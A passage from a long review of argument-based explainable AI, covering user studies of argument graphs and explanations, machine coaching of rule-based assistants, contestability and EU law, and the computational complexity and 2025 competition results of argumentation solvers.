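| Anonymity between tasks | Two graphs with the same shape get the same ranking, whatever they are about | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| Anonymity within a task | Arguments in equivalent positions get the same strength | 71.5% | 91.4% |
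| Void precedence | An argument without attackers is stronger than one with attackers | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| Maximality | An argument without attackers gets the highest strength | 38.8% | 57.2% |

The graph raised compliance with all five principles, with effects ranging from medium for maximality to very large for anonymity between tasks. But following these principles is not the same as reasoning well, because most of them require readers to ignore what the arguments say. In one task, an argument that tennis officials should give young players more money had no attackers, so maximality required the rating "very strong" even from participants who disagreed with it. Only 21% of the students with a graph and 12% of those without one gave the top rating to both unattacked arguments in that task.

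A pharmacist also has good reason to break the principle. If the clinic tested the wrong patient and nobody has entered the family doctor's correction, the clinic's report is false but has no attackers in the graph. A reader who has learned to judge arguments by their position would trust it completely, so a graph that improves agreement with the theory could make this kind of error harder to catch. Showing each argument's source and date in its box might counteract this by giving people something besides the arrows to judge it by.

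Graphs also take some learning. In the control questions after the tutorial, about a quarter of the students failed to choose the right graph for a short text from three options. A second study in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (Teovanović, Vesic and Yun, 2026) only partly confirmed the benefit of graphs. The benefit did not extend to new principles such as simple reinstatement, the pattern in the penicillin chain. A brief tutorial improved results on several principles, and people who had no graph did better when they drew one. A hospital could have pharmacists draw a few cases during training before they rely on finished diagrams.

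### Explanations in use

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two survey experiments that used a mock-up of a recommender system the Dutch police use to advise the public. The first, with 717 participants, tested explanations of the procedure, of the reasons, and of both together. The second, with 1,005 participants, added specific instructions for getting the outcome a person wanted. The paper reports that every kind of explanation increased trust, and that in the first experiment explanations also made people more likely to follow the recommendation. It suggests that people may respond to the government's effort to explain itself, regardless of what the explanation contains.

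This is encouraging for a police force, but less so for anyone who hopes explanations will expose mistakes. If an explanation's content makes little difference to trust, a poor reason may reassure people nearly as much as a good one.

Police officers reacted differently. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch officers and found that explanations did not affect their trust. The officers followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. Members of the public who use the police system may have no such judgement to compare its advice with, which could explain the difference. The officers' habit protects against some bad advice, but also means that a system will rarely correct an officer who is wrong.

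Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians at two German hospitals about ten patients who had briefly lost consciousness. A statistical model chose among epilepsy, fainting and psychogenic seizures, and a program put the results of standard explanation methods into three sentence patterns:

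- Attribution: because the patient has these two features, the diagnosis is most likely epilepsy.
- Counterfactual: if these two features had been different, the diagnosis would most likely have been fainting.
- Exclusion: because the patient has these two features, fainting can most likely be ruled out.

The physicians found the attribution sentences the most comprehensible and the most plausible. They gave all three kinds of explanation low ratings on whether they would explain a case to a colleague in a similar way. In interviews, they said they had no information on how reliable the predictions and explanations were, and they disliked getting the same kinds of explanation for easy and difficult cases. Some wanted extra material, such as graphics or statistics on similar patients, while others worried about overload.

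The physicians often ruled out alternatives when they explained a diagnosis themselves, yet they rated this pattern poorly when the program used it. Asking experts which explanation they like is therefore an unreliable way to find out which one they need. The program's exclusion sentences may also just have been bad examples, since each relied on only two features.

The attribution sentences had an advantage that readers could not see. If the model's two most important features were not on a list that medical experts had approved for that diagnosis, the program replaced them with less important features from the list. This makes an explanation more plausible but less faithful to the model. A model that relied on medically irrelevant features would have looked sound to the physicians, who could have recognised the fault if they had been shown it.

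Feeling that one understands an explanation is also different from understanding it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a program that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They compared SHAP charts with charts and text from a simpler method, which shows how the estimate would change if one feature had a normal value. Ninety-four members of the public rated their understanding on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings were 6.6 for the text, 5.6 for the SHAP charts and 5.5 for the simpler charts. The ratings from 69 medical students were 6.7, 6.2 and 6.8, respectively.

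Rago and colleagues then asked what the percentages in the explanation meant and offered four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Medical students did better than chance for the simpler method, at roughly 39%, but not for SHAP. The public did no better than chance for either. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have been too hard. Even so, people who rate their understanding above the middle of the scale should be able to say what the numbers mean.

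People can still make good use of an explanation if it shows them what to do. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, had 213 people adjust a virtual egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg. A program recommended settings, and the explanation showed which of them to change. Explanations in the form of a bar chart, a list of rules or a text all raised the success rate and reduced the number of attempts, with no clear difference between the formats. These explanations gave people useful information they otherwise lacked. The pharmacist's task is different because she has to decide whether the information is right.

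### Does any of this help people find faults?

The studies differ in how close they came to a real argumentation system, and in which outcomes they measured.

| Study | What people saw | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Police recommender experiments | A mock-up of a system in actual use | Trust, following advice |
| Selten and colleagues | A mock predictive policing system | Trust, following advice |
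| Liedeker and colleagues | Text in argument form, based on a statistical model | Liking, willingness to explain in the same way |
| Rago and colleagues | Charts and text about a risk calculator | Trust, felt and tested understanding |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Charts, rules and text about an optimiser | Success at a task, trust, felt understanding |
| Rahwan and colleagues, Cramer and Guillaume, Vesic and colleagues | Arguments that the researchers had written | Agreement with formal theory |

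None of these studies tested a working argumentation system. The police experiments used mock-ups, and Rago and colleagues explained QCancer, a real program that does not reason by argument. No study gave people a system with known faults and counted how many they found. The case for using argument-based explanations to catch errors therefore rests mainly on people being able to read the reasons, not on evidence that they read them critically.

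Higher trust can even lead people to reject fewer of a system's errors. Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and people follow 70% of its advice whether it is right or wrong. They reject 30 of the 100 errors. If an explanation raises the share they follow to 85% for both right and wrong advice, they reject only 15. The average result may still improve, because they also accept more of the right advice. An explanation helps with errors only if it lowers people's trust in wrong advice relative to right advice.

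A hospital could test whether explanations help pharmacists catch errors by planting faults in its own system and giving them both right and wrong recommendations. One group would see only the advice, a second would see the advice with a text explanation, and a third would see the advice with a graph. The hospital would count both the errors each group caught and the good recommendations it rejected, because a group that rejected every recommendation would catch every error. It would also ask the pharmacists to identify the faulty statement, since someone who rejects the advice on a hunch can't tell anyone what to repair.

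The faults should include wrong facts, wrong rules and missing arguments. A wrong fact, such as a test result from another patient, is probably the easiest to catch if the explanation states it next to its source. A wrong rule takes more knowledge to catch, because the reader has to see that a plausible sentence doesn't fit this patient. A missing argument is the hardest to catch, because every sentence in the explanation may be true. For example, if nobody has written a rule about kidney disease, the explanation won't mention the patient's kidneys. An interface could help by listing the facts in the patient's record that no argument used, so that the pharmacist might notice the one that should have mattered.

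## Correcting and contesting the reasoning

A pharmacist who finds a fault in the hospital system may want to change one decision or all later ones. If the allergy entry belongs to another patient, she contests the decision about this patient, and the rules can stay as they are. If the system has no rule about kidney disease, she needs to correct its general knowledge, which will affect every later patient with that condition.

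Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, illustrate the difference with a bank that uses three rules:

- Applicants who have a job and have taken no career breaks are in continuous employment.
- Applicants in continuous employment get a loan.
- Other applicants do not.

An applicant who took parental leave can object to the refusal without knowing the reason for it. If the bank shows her the rules it applied, she can also object to the inference that her leave made her "not in continuous employment". A bank manager or a regulator can object to the definition of continuous employment, with no particular applicant in mind.

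In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) give these roles to different people. People directly affected by a decision may appeal against it, authorised outside bodies may audit the algorithm, and the organisation's representatives are responsible for changing it. Audits matter because some faults can be seen only across many cases. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, cited in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025), a biased model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters, a pattern that no family could have found in its own file.

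### Machine Coaching

With a personal assistant, one person can both contest decisions and correct the rules, because the rules describe that person's own wishes. The computer scientist Loizos Michael, in *Machine Coaching*, proposes a procedure for this:

1. The system makes a decision and, when asked, gives the facts and rules behind it.
2. If the coach finds the decision or the reasons wrong, he or she objects with a rule.
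3. The system adds this rule and ranks it above every existing rule that conflicts with it.
4. The system uses the enlarged set of rules in the next situation, and the cycle repeats.

Unlike someone who writes a policy from scratch, a coach only has to react to situations, not foresee them. In a later article for *ERCIM News*, Michael adds that the coach can be an expert or a casual user, and can question the reasons for a decision even when the decision is right. The system can also work alone for a while and then have the coach review a selection of its decisions.

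Michael's example is a phone assistant. Its initial rules tell it not to interrupt the user in a meeting at work or between midnight and 6 a.m. One Tuesday it silences a call, and the user asks why. The assistant answers that the call came at 11:30 a.m. on a working day, during a meeting. The user replies that it may interrupt when the user's spouse calls. Suppose the spouse then calls in the middle of a presentation, and the user objects again. The assistant now has a rule, an exception and an exception to the exception:

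- Rule: if I am at work and in a meeting, do not interrupt me.
- Exception: if my spouse calls, you may interrupt me.
- Exception to the exception: if I am giving a presentation, do not interrupt me.

| Call | With the initial rules | After the exception | After the exception to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague, during a meeting | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| The spouse, during a meeting | Silent | Rings | Rings |
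| The spouse, during a presentation at a meeting | Silent | Rings | Silent |
| The spouse, at 3 a.m. | Silent | Rings | Rings |

When rules conflict, the system follows the newest one that applies, because it has the highest priority. The old rules stay unchanged, so the system still handles colleagues' calls as before.

The last row is a side effect. The user was talking about meetings, but the exception also conflicts with the rule about nights, and the assistant ranks the exception above both rules.

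Michael compares coaching with a program that learns only from what the user does. Such a program would need several accepted calls to detect a pattern, and it could infer the wrong one. If the spouse's only calls came at night during an overseas trip, the program might drop the rule about nights altogether.

### What the learning guarantee covers

Michael proves that coaching can work efficiently. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1, the system reaches, with probability at least 1 − δ, a set of rules that the coach would not object to in a fraction of at least 1 − ε of new situations. The time this takes grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, and the sizes of the coach's policy and the situations.

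With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for instance, the coach can be 99% confident of having nothing to object to in at least 95% of future situations. The system stops learning after a long enough run without objections. A set of rules that deserved an objection in more than 5% of situations would have a probability below 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%, of getting through 90 situations in a row without one. The run required in the full proof is somewhat longer because the system tries many sets of rules.

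The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The coach has a fixed set of rules in mind, and their priorities fit into a single order.
- The coach objects whenever the explanation uses a rule the coach doesn't hold, includes a rule that does no work, omits a rule the coach would use, or leaves a counterargument unanswered.
- New situations come from the same distribution as those in the coaching sessions.
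- The facts of each situation are beyond dispute.

Real use could easily violate each of these. A busy coach may let a bad reason pass because the decision was right. Opening a children's ward changes a hospital's mix of patients, and a laboratory can send the wrong result.

Even when all four hold, the guarantee covers only whether the coach approves, not whether the coach is right. A coach who wrongly believes that penicillin is safe for allergic patients will get a system that reliably recommends it to them. Michael calls such guarantees subjective and recommends the method for repetitive everyday tasks in which mistakes have no critical consequences. That recommendation excludes letting a pharmacist add rules directly to a system that treats patients.

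### Experiments with algorithmic coaches

Markos, Thoma and Michael (2022), in *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches*, tested the method with programs as coaches. They generated 132 target policies over 20 yes-or-no conditions. For each policy, they sampled 1,000 situations, recorded the policy's answers, and left out situations where it had none. The coach received 70% of the remaining situations as examples but never saw the policy. The other 30% served as the final test. The learner started with no rules, and the coach advised it as they went through 500 further situations.

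| Coach | How it chose its advice | Correct in the final test | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, cautious | All the conditions on the tree's path to its answer | 93% | 4% |
| Decision tree, general | A shorter part of that path leading to the same answer | 93% | 1% |
| Random forest | The most specific path among those of 20 trees that agreed with the majority | 84% | 3% |
| Evolutionary search | Variations on a rule, favouring those that improved the learner's answers to the examples | 80% | 1% |

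Markos and colleagues estimate from their plots that around 10 to 20 pieces of advice were enough for relatively high performance. They set no threshold for "high", and the accuracies in the table were measured after all the advice had been given.

The quality of the advice made a large difference. The cautious tree's narrow rules almost never misled the learner. The general tree's broader rules caused some mistakes, but later advice corrected most of them. With the forest and the evolutionary search, new advice probably introduced nearly as many errors as it removed.

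With the two tree coaches, the learner ended up agreeing with its coach in 96% of test situations. But these coaches had already learned the policy from hundreds of labelled examples, and the experiments don't show what advantage coaching a learner has over using the tree directly. Markos and colleagues plan to compare coaching with programs that learn ranked rules directly from examples.

These experiments could not capture how human coaches differ from programs. Most people can't write logical rules, they get tired, and they may be inconsistent. Markos and colleagues leave open whether people would give advice like any of the four programs or find coaching easy. The tests also used only single-step rules and situations in which every fact was known, while the phone assistant already chains several rules together.

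In a study with people, researchers also couldn't check the results against the target policy, because only the coach would know it. They could give volunteers a written policy to teach, but Markos and colleagues warn that this might suppress the volunteers' natural reactions.

### Does contestable AI need argumentation?

Leofante and colleagues argue that a contestable system needs an explanation, a way for people to state grounds for an objection, a way to correct whatever they successfully object to, and a form of interaction that connects these three. The refused applicant would see that her career break led to the refusal and reply that the break was parental leave. If her objection succeeded, the bank would add an exception to its definition of continuous employment. Argumentation can represent her objection as an attack and the exception as a new rule, so the explanation given to the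 next applicant would reflect the change.

They contrast this with counterfactual explanations, which would tell her that she would have received the loan without the break. Such an explanation takes the decision for granted, gives her no reasoning to dispute and doesn't let her ask follow-up questions.

The paper's title overstates what its argument supports. The bank's rules are ordinary "if" statements, and a programmer could add the exception without an argumentation framework. Leofante and colleagues also cite FIND, a tool that reduced bias in a text classifier by letting people switch off individual neurons and retrain it. People can therefore challenge and repair a system that doesn't reason by argument. The stronger case for argumentation is that a single representation can serve for explanation, objection and repair. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that combining the existing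 pieces into a complete system will take considerable engineering.

### An appeal as a formal dialogue

Dignum and colleagues start from the difference between an explanation and a justification. A bank might explain that it refused a loan because of the applicant's age, but under anti-discrimination law that alone would not justify the refusal. The bank would have to show that its decision follows an acceptable policy, such as requiring borrowers to repay their loans before they retire.

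In their proposal, the applicant and the bank's representative take turns putting forward three types of argument. A supposition is a bare claim, an association derives a conclusion from premises, and a perception reports a fact from the system's input. Suppositions are generally the weakest and perceptions the strongest. The table combines their examples about a youth loan into one dialogue.

| Speaker | Argument | Type |
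|---|---|---|
| Bank | Your loan should be rejected | Supposition |
| Applicant | My loan should not be rejected | Supposition, which amounts to asking why |
| Bank | You cannot apply for a youth loan, because you are over 18 | Association |
| Applicant | I can, because I am under 25 and unemployed | Association, stronger if the loan's conditions contain this exception |
| Bank | Your identity card shows that you are 26 | Perception, which defeats the premise "under 25" |

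If the applicant has no answer, her appeal fails. If she shows that the bank misread the card, the bank must respond, and her appeal succeeds if it can't. Applicants could also appeal by pointing out that someone in the same position got a loan, or that the bank applied the wrong norm.

The dialogue requires only the system's inputs and outputs, so it works for a neural network as well as a set of rules. This is also a weakness, because the representative's reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision. A model could refuse an applicant because of her postcode, and the bank could still win the appeal by citing her age and the loan's conditions. The appeal would show that the refusal was permissible, but it would not reveal the model's bias, which an audit would have to find.

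The institution also decides which types of argument to admit. A bank could avoid one of the most obvious complaints about unfairness by excluding comparisons with other customers. Dignum and colleagues therefore suggest people should be able to contest the list of admissible arguments too. A prototype automatic arbitrator exists, but they report no trial with real appeals.

### Competing hypotheses instead of one recommendation

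An appeal comes after a decision, but evaluative AI involves people earlier by presenting competing hypotheses and leaving the choice to them. Yin and colleagues cite studies in which giving people a single recommendation with an explanation led them to accept or dismiss it without enough thought.

One proposal uses a weighted bipolar framework to rank hypotheses. In a simplified medical example, symptoms such as fever and a cough support or attack possible diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. If every argument starts with a score of 0.5, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, scores 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a starting score or add evidence, and the program recalculates the ranking.

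Yin and colleagues want a hypothesis never to drop in rank when it gains supporting evidence, and they report that several existing formulas guarantee this. They leave open whether rankings stay stable when scores change slightly. This matters for the tied treatments, because a tiny increase in the score of one treatment's evidence could put that treatment first. An interface should therefore present near-ties as ties. It also has to show the evidence behind each rank, because a hypothesis with strong evidence on both sides can score the same as one with no evidence.

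*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* proposes linking each argument to the passage it came from, which would also help people check arguments written by language models. It raises two questions that apply to both proposals: whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working alone, and how easily people can find the mistakes. Neither paper tests its proposal with users, so the case for showing hypotheses rests on studies of problems with recommendations.

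### When a correction makes things worse

Michael acknowledges that a rule added on a user's advice can be wrong and lead to later mistakes. Giving new advice priority makes this worse, because a mistaken rule immediately defeats any sound rule that contradicts it. The user can add another correction, but only after noticing the mistake.

A rule that sounds correct can also change conclusions in other situations without causing any conflict. In another of Michael's dialogues, the phone rings loudly during a weekend work trip abroad, and the user tells the assistant that being on a work trip abroad counts as being at work. The assistant adds this rule, which contradicts nothing it knows. But the rule also applies in the user's hotel at ten in the evening, so the assistant will turn the volume down there too, and the user may miss a call from home. A program that looks only for dilemmas would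 not flag this.

Saved test cases also partly solve this problem if the system shows the coach every decision the rule would change before accepting it. A hospital could let the pharmacist contest the advice for one patient immediately, but send her proposed rule to a committee with a list of the past cases it affects. Separating the two steps also limits abuse. A loan applicant should be able to present evidence of parental leave, but not add a rule that everyone with his surname gets a loan.

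The opposite problem is an organisation that listens to objections but does not act on them. A bank could record every objection, show the applicant a recalculated graph and still refuse the loan. Dignum and colleagues attach obligations and permissions to each possible outcome of an appeal, so a successful appeal could oblige the bank to reconsider. Software can record that obligation, but someone with authority over the loan has to carry it out.

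### What European law requires

Two European laws impose duties of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. People have the right to human intervention and to contest the decision where Article 22 permits it on the basis of a contract or consent. Prajescu and Confalonieri also point to Articles 13 to 15, which require "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR does not specify a procedure for contesting a decision, as Dignum and colleagues note.

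Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Euronews (2025) lists assessing loan applications as a high-risk use. Article 86 can apply even when an employee makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR may not. However, Article 86 does not give people a right to challenge the decision.

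The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's dates in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, apply only from 2 December 2027. The amendment does not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. It is unclear whether someone can use this right yet, because an organisation could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

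| Duty | Applies from | What an argument record could supply | What else the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15: information about the logic | May 2018 | The rules and priorities in readable form | Wording that the person can understand |
| GDPR, Article 22: human intervention and a chance to contest | May 2018 | A statement to dispute and the effect of changing it | A person with the authority to change the decision |
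| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of a decision | 2 August 2026, with the uncertainty about high-risk systems | The facts, the reasons and the objections they defeated | An account of how staff used the output |
| AI Act, requirements for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 | Output that staff can interpret and question | Risk management and suitable data |

The hospital system might fall outside Article 86, which doesn't cover systems that count as high-risk because they are medical products and not because Annex III lists their use. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the requirements for high-risk products apply from 2 August 2028.

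Builders also have few official standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems was ready, and it concerns quality management. For now, a bank that wants to use an argument record has to judge for itself whether the record gives an applicant a "clear and meaningful" explanation. A record of the arguments that produced the refusal is a good starting point. It is much less risky than a graph drawn afterwards from a neural network, which may misstate the main elements of the decision and lead the applicant to contest the wrong ones.

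## Computing time and the size of problems that can be handled

An argument-based system must recompute which arguments it can accept after each correction, often while someone waits. It can do this immediately for the four arguments about penicillin, whichever semantics it uses. With thousands of arguments, the wait depends on the semantics, the cycles in the graph, and whether the program builds every argument its rules allow.

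### Why some semantics are fast and others slow

To find the grounded extension, a program can track how many of each argument's attackers it hasn't yet rejected, and accept the argument when that number reaches zero. It never makes a tentative choice that it might have to undo, and it processes each attack only a couple of times. A graph with 100,000 arguments and a million attacks therefore takes a few million simple steps, or about a second on an ordinary computer.

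Under the preferred and stable semantics, a program can resolve a pair of arguments that attack each other in two ways, by accepting one or the other. Thirty unrelated pairs, or 60 arguments, therefore produce 2³⁰ preferred extensions, which is more than a billion. A program can answer a question about one argument without listing them all, but no known method is fast on every graph.

Deciding credulous acceptance can be as hard as drawing up a staff rota. For each nurse and shift, "she works" and "she doesn't work" attack each other. Each requirement becomes an objection, such as "nobody covers Monday night", and every argument that would meet the requirement attacks that objection. All the objections attack the argument "a rota is possible". A system accepts this argument credulously exactly when some rota meets every requirement. A fast method for credulous acceptance would therefore give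 a fast method for rotas and for many other problems for which none is known. *Argumentation Frameworks Induced by Assumption-based Argumentation* (Lehtonen, Rapberger and colleagues, 2023) uses the same construction with logical formulas in place of rotas.

Sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics can be harder still. To show that an argument is not sceptically accepted, the program needs to find only one preferred extension without it. But to confirm that a set is preferred, the program has to rule out every larger admissible set that contains it, which takes another search. *ICCMA 2023* (Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen) gives the complexity class of each question. "Complete" means the question is among the hardest in its class.

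| Question about an argument | Class | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | P | The time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size |
| Does some complete, preferred or stable extension contain it? | NP-complete | If the answer is yes, there is a set of arguments that proves it, and a program can check that set quickly |
| Do all stable extensions contain it? | coNP-complete | If the answer is no, there is a stable extension that proves it, and a program can check it quickly |
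| Is it in the ideal extension? | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | A program could answer quickly if it had a helper that instantly answered a small number of NP questions |
| Does some semi-stable extension contain it? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | If the answer is yes, an extension proves it, but checking that extension is itself a hard problem |
| Do all preferred, or all semi-stable, extensions contain it? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | If the answer is no, an extension proves it, but checking that extension is itself a hard problem |

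These classes describe the worst graphs of each size, not typical ones. Flat assumption-based frameworks have the same classes for the complete, preferred and stable semantics. Adding support can make computation harder. *Non-flat ABA is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation* (2023) analyses frameworks with both attack and support in which even the grounded extension becomes hard to compute. Numerical strengths take comparatively little time to compute if the graph has no cycles, since the program calculates each argument's strength only once.

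### How a few rules produce thousands of arguments

A fast method for graphs is of little use if the graph itself is enormous. Suppose a blood sample passes through ten stages on its way to a result. At each stage, either a barcode scan or a nurse's signature is enough to show that it is still the right sample:

- right_1 ← scan_1
- right_1 ← signature_1
- right_2 ← right_1, scan_2
- right_2 ← right_1, signature_2

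and so on up to right_10. This makes 20 rules and 20 assumptions. There are two arguments for right_1, four for right_2 and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for right_10, one for each combination of scans and signatures. With the 20 assumptions, which also count as arguments, the graph has 2,066. Twenty stages would need only 40 rules but give more than a million arguments for the last statement alone. The number grows even faster when rules combine several earlier conclusions. If each rule needs two of them, four levels and 30 rules are enough for 32,768 arguments with the same conclusion.

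Circular rules are worse because they can make the graph of arguments infinite. If *p* follows from *q* and *q* from *p*, each extra pass round the loop creates a new argument. On infinite graphs, even the grounded semantics loses its main advantage. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) covers infinite graphs in which each argument has finitely many attackers. On these graphs, a program can eventually confirm that an argument is in the grounded extension, but it may run forever if the argument isn't.

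Lehtonen and colleagues make the number of arguments finite by merging those that have the same assumptions and conclusion. This doesn't affect acceptance, but it discards the chain of rules, which a user may want to read. It also doesn't help with the blood sample, because all 1,024 arguments use different assumptions.

Variables also make problems larger. A hospital would write one rule saying that a patient who is allergic to a drug should not get it. Most solvers need a separate copy of the rule for each pair of patient and drug, so 1,000 patients and 200 drugs turn one rule into 200,000, even if the records contain only 300 allergies. *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (Diller, Gaggl and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that avoids most of these copies for ASPIC+. The program uses Datalog, a database query language, to find the combinations that the facts can support,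 and copies the rule only for those. The paper proves that the extensions stay the same.

### Letting another solver do the search

Most fast solvers translate the question into a problem that other programs already handle well. One choice is satisfiability, the problem of finding true or false values that make a logical formula true. For the penicillin example under the stable semantics, each argument gets a variable, and each condition says that an argument is in exactly when its attackers are out:

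- *a* is in exactly when *d* is out.
- *d* is in exactly when *a* is out.
- *b* is in exactly when *a* is out.
- *c* is in exactly when *b* is out.

To check whether the system can accept penicillin, the program adds the condition that *c* is in, and the satisfiability solver returns {*a*, *c*}. To test sceptical acceptance, it adds the condition that *c* is out and gets the counterexample {*b*, *d*}. For the preferred semantics, it can find an admissible set and keep enlarging it until no larger admissible set contains it. Modern satisfiability solvers record why a combination failed and skip others that would fail for the same reason, so they often examine only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

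Answer set programming works similarly, but the programmer writes the conditions as rules with negation as failure, much like Dung's two-rule program. It suits rule-based knowledge because the solver can work on the rules directly. For the blood sample, the solver would decide which of the 20 assumptions to accept and derive the ten statements from them, without building the 2,066 arguments. ASPforABA, a solver for assumption-based frameworks, uses this method.

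Lehtonen and colleagues also found a way to keep the graph but make it much smaller. For each statement, their translation adds two assumptions, one that the statement is derivable and one that it isn't. Later rules can refer to the first of these instead of repeating every way of deriving the statement. The blood sample example needs only 60 arguments: 20 original assumptions, 20 new ones and 20 rules. In a test on 2,400 generated frameworks without circular rules, the new translation solved 2,371 within ten minutes each, while an older one that built the arguments in full solved 195. The drawback is that a reader of the smaller graph would see arguments such as "right_3 is not derivable", which nobody at the hospital wrote.

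This saving depends on the framework being flat, meaning that no rule can have an assumption as its conclusion. *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* gives theoretical reasons to think that translating a non-flat framework into a graph cannot avoid exponentially many arguments.

### The 2025 solver competition

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) has compared solvers every two years since 2015. Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner describe the 2025 set-up in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*. They chose 322 abstract frameworks of at least 100 arguments each, mostly from existing generators. Each question was about an argument picked at random from those that had attackers and did not attack themselves. Exact solvers had 1,200 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory for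 each framework. They also had to support many of their answers with a set of arguments, which the organisers checked.

ICCMA ranks exact solvers by PAR-2, the average number of seconds they take per framework, with each unsolved framework counted as 2,400 seconds, twice the limit. Lower scores are better. A solver that answers 95 of 100 questions in one second each and fails on the other five scores about 121, almost entirely because of the failures. The table gives the winning scores from ICCMA's *Results and Data*. The last column is calculated from the score, since each failure adds 2,400 to the total.

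| Task | Winner | Average PAR-2 | Solved at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous acceptance, complete or preferred | mu-toksia | 88.2 | 311 of 322 |
| Credulous acceptance, stable | Fudge | 72.9 | 313 |
| Credulous acceptance, semi-stable | mu-toksia | 136.6 | 304 |
| Sceptical acceptance, preferred | mu-toksia | 127.2 | 305 |
| Sceptical acceptance, stable | Fudge | 103.2 | 309 |
| Sceptical acceptance, semi-stable | Scallop | 173.0 | 299 |
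| Find one preferred extension | Fudge | 97.7 | 309 |
| Find one stable extension | Scallop | 99.0 | 309 |
| Find one semi-stable extension | mu-toksia | 169.3 | 300 |
| Find the ideal extension | Fudge | 200.1 | 296 |

Some of the wins were very narrow. Fudge's average for the first task was 89.4, so one more solved framework could have put it ahead of mu-toksia. More importantly, the best solver left at most 17 frameworks unsolved when deciding sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics, which is in theory one of the hardest problems. Lagniez, Mailly and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Results of ICCMA 2021*, had already concluded from earlier competitions that good techniques often overcome the theoretical difficulty.

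A separate track tests how solvers perform after corrections by giving each one a framework, then a series of changes and questions. Scallop did better than mu-toksia on three of the four tasks. On sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics, mu-toksia averaged 581 and Scallop 2,349. The organisers' earlier slides listed 230 for Scallop on this task, before Wallner (2026), in *ICCMA 2025*, announced the updated results in February 2026. The organisers note in both versions that the solvers disagreed on one answer.

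A pharmacist at a counter can't wait the twenty minutes that a competition allows, and an average PAR-2 score doesn't show how many answers arrived within a second. A hospital should set its own time limit and decide what to show when the solver exceeds it. The grounded extension is a safe fallback because every preferred extension contains all of its arguments and none of those it attacks. The program can therefore report the former as accepted and the latter as rejected, treat both results as final, and mark the remaining arguments "not yet known".

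### Easy real problems and hard artificial ones

The competition also had 320 assumption-based frameworks. ASPforABA won all six tasks, with averages from 162 to 344, and solved at least 275 frameworks in each. A version of a solver called 100BA came second every time, with averages from 248 to 499. AcbAr, which uses Lehtonen and colleagues' translation into graphs, averaged between 655 and 937. Other solvers handled some frameworks that ASPforABA could not.

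These frameworks came from three generators:

| Source | Frameworks | How the organisers describe them |
|---|---|---|
| Generator from the previous competition | 80 | Random |
| ABCgen | 120 | Crafted to be "hard" |
| Benchmarks from the Wild | 120 | Inspired by a real application, and "computationally simple" for these tasks |

According to ICCMA's *Benchmarks* and *Solvers*, the four researchers who wrote ABCgen also wrote 100BA, and two of them wrote ASPforABA. That is not improper, since people who build solvers know best what makes a problem difficult. But difficulty that experts add deliberately is weak evidence of how often a hospital or a police force would encounter it.

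The frameworks based on a real application are some evidence that solver speed need not be the bottleneck in practice. A plausible reason is that people tend to write policies as a general rule with exceptions, and exceptions to those, which produces long chains of attacks but few cycles. Without cycles, the grounded extension leaves no argument undecided. A builder can check a particular system by computing the grounded extension for some typical cases and counting the undecided arguments. If only 12 remain, a brute-force search has 4,096 combinations to try.

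The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from generated cases that imitate a single application. Daphne Odekerken originally wrote the generator for other reasoning tasks, and questions such as whether new facts could change a conclusion may be much harder. The competition also leaves out priorities between rules, which the salary policy depends on, and rules with variables. Diller and colleagues report a lack of rule-based benchmarks from real problems, and say that Arg2P, the main existing system for ASPIC+-like rules with variables, is impractical for large cases.

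### Approximate and learned solvers

In the competition's heuristics track, solvers had 60 seconds per question, and a wrong answer simply earned no point. The table compares the highest number of correct answers with the results of HARPER++, which bases its answers on the grounded extension, and FastAFGCN, one of a family of solvers that use neural networks.

| Question | Best solver | HARPER++ | FastAFGCN |
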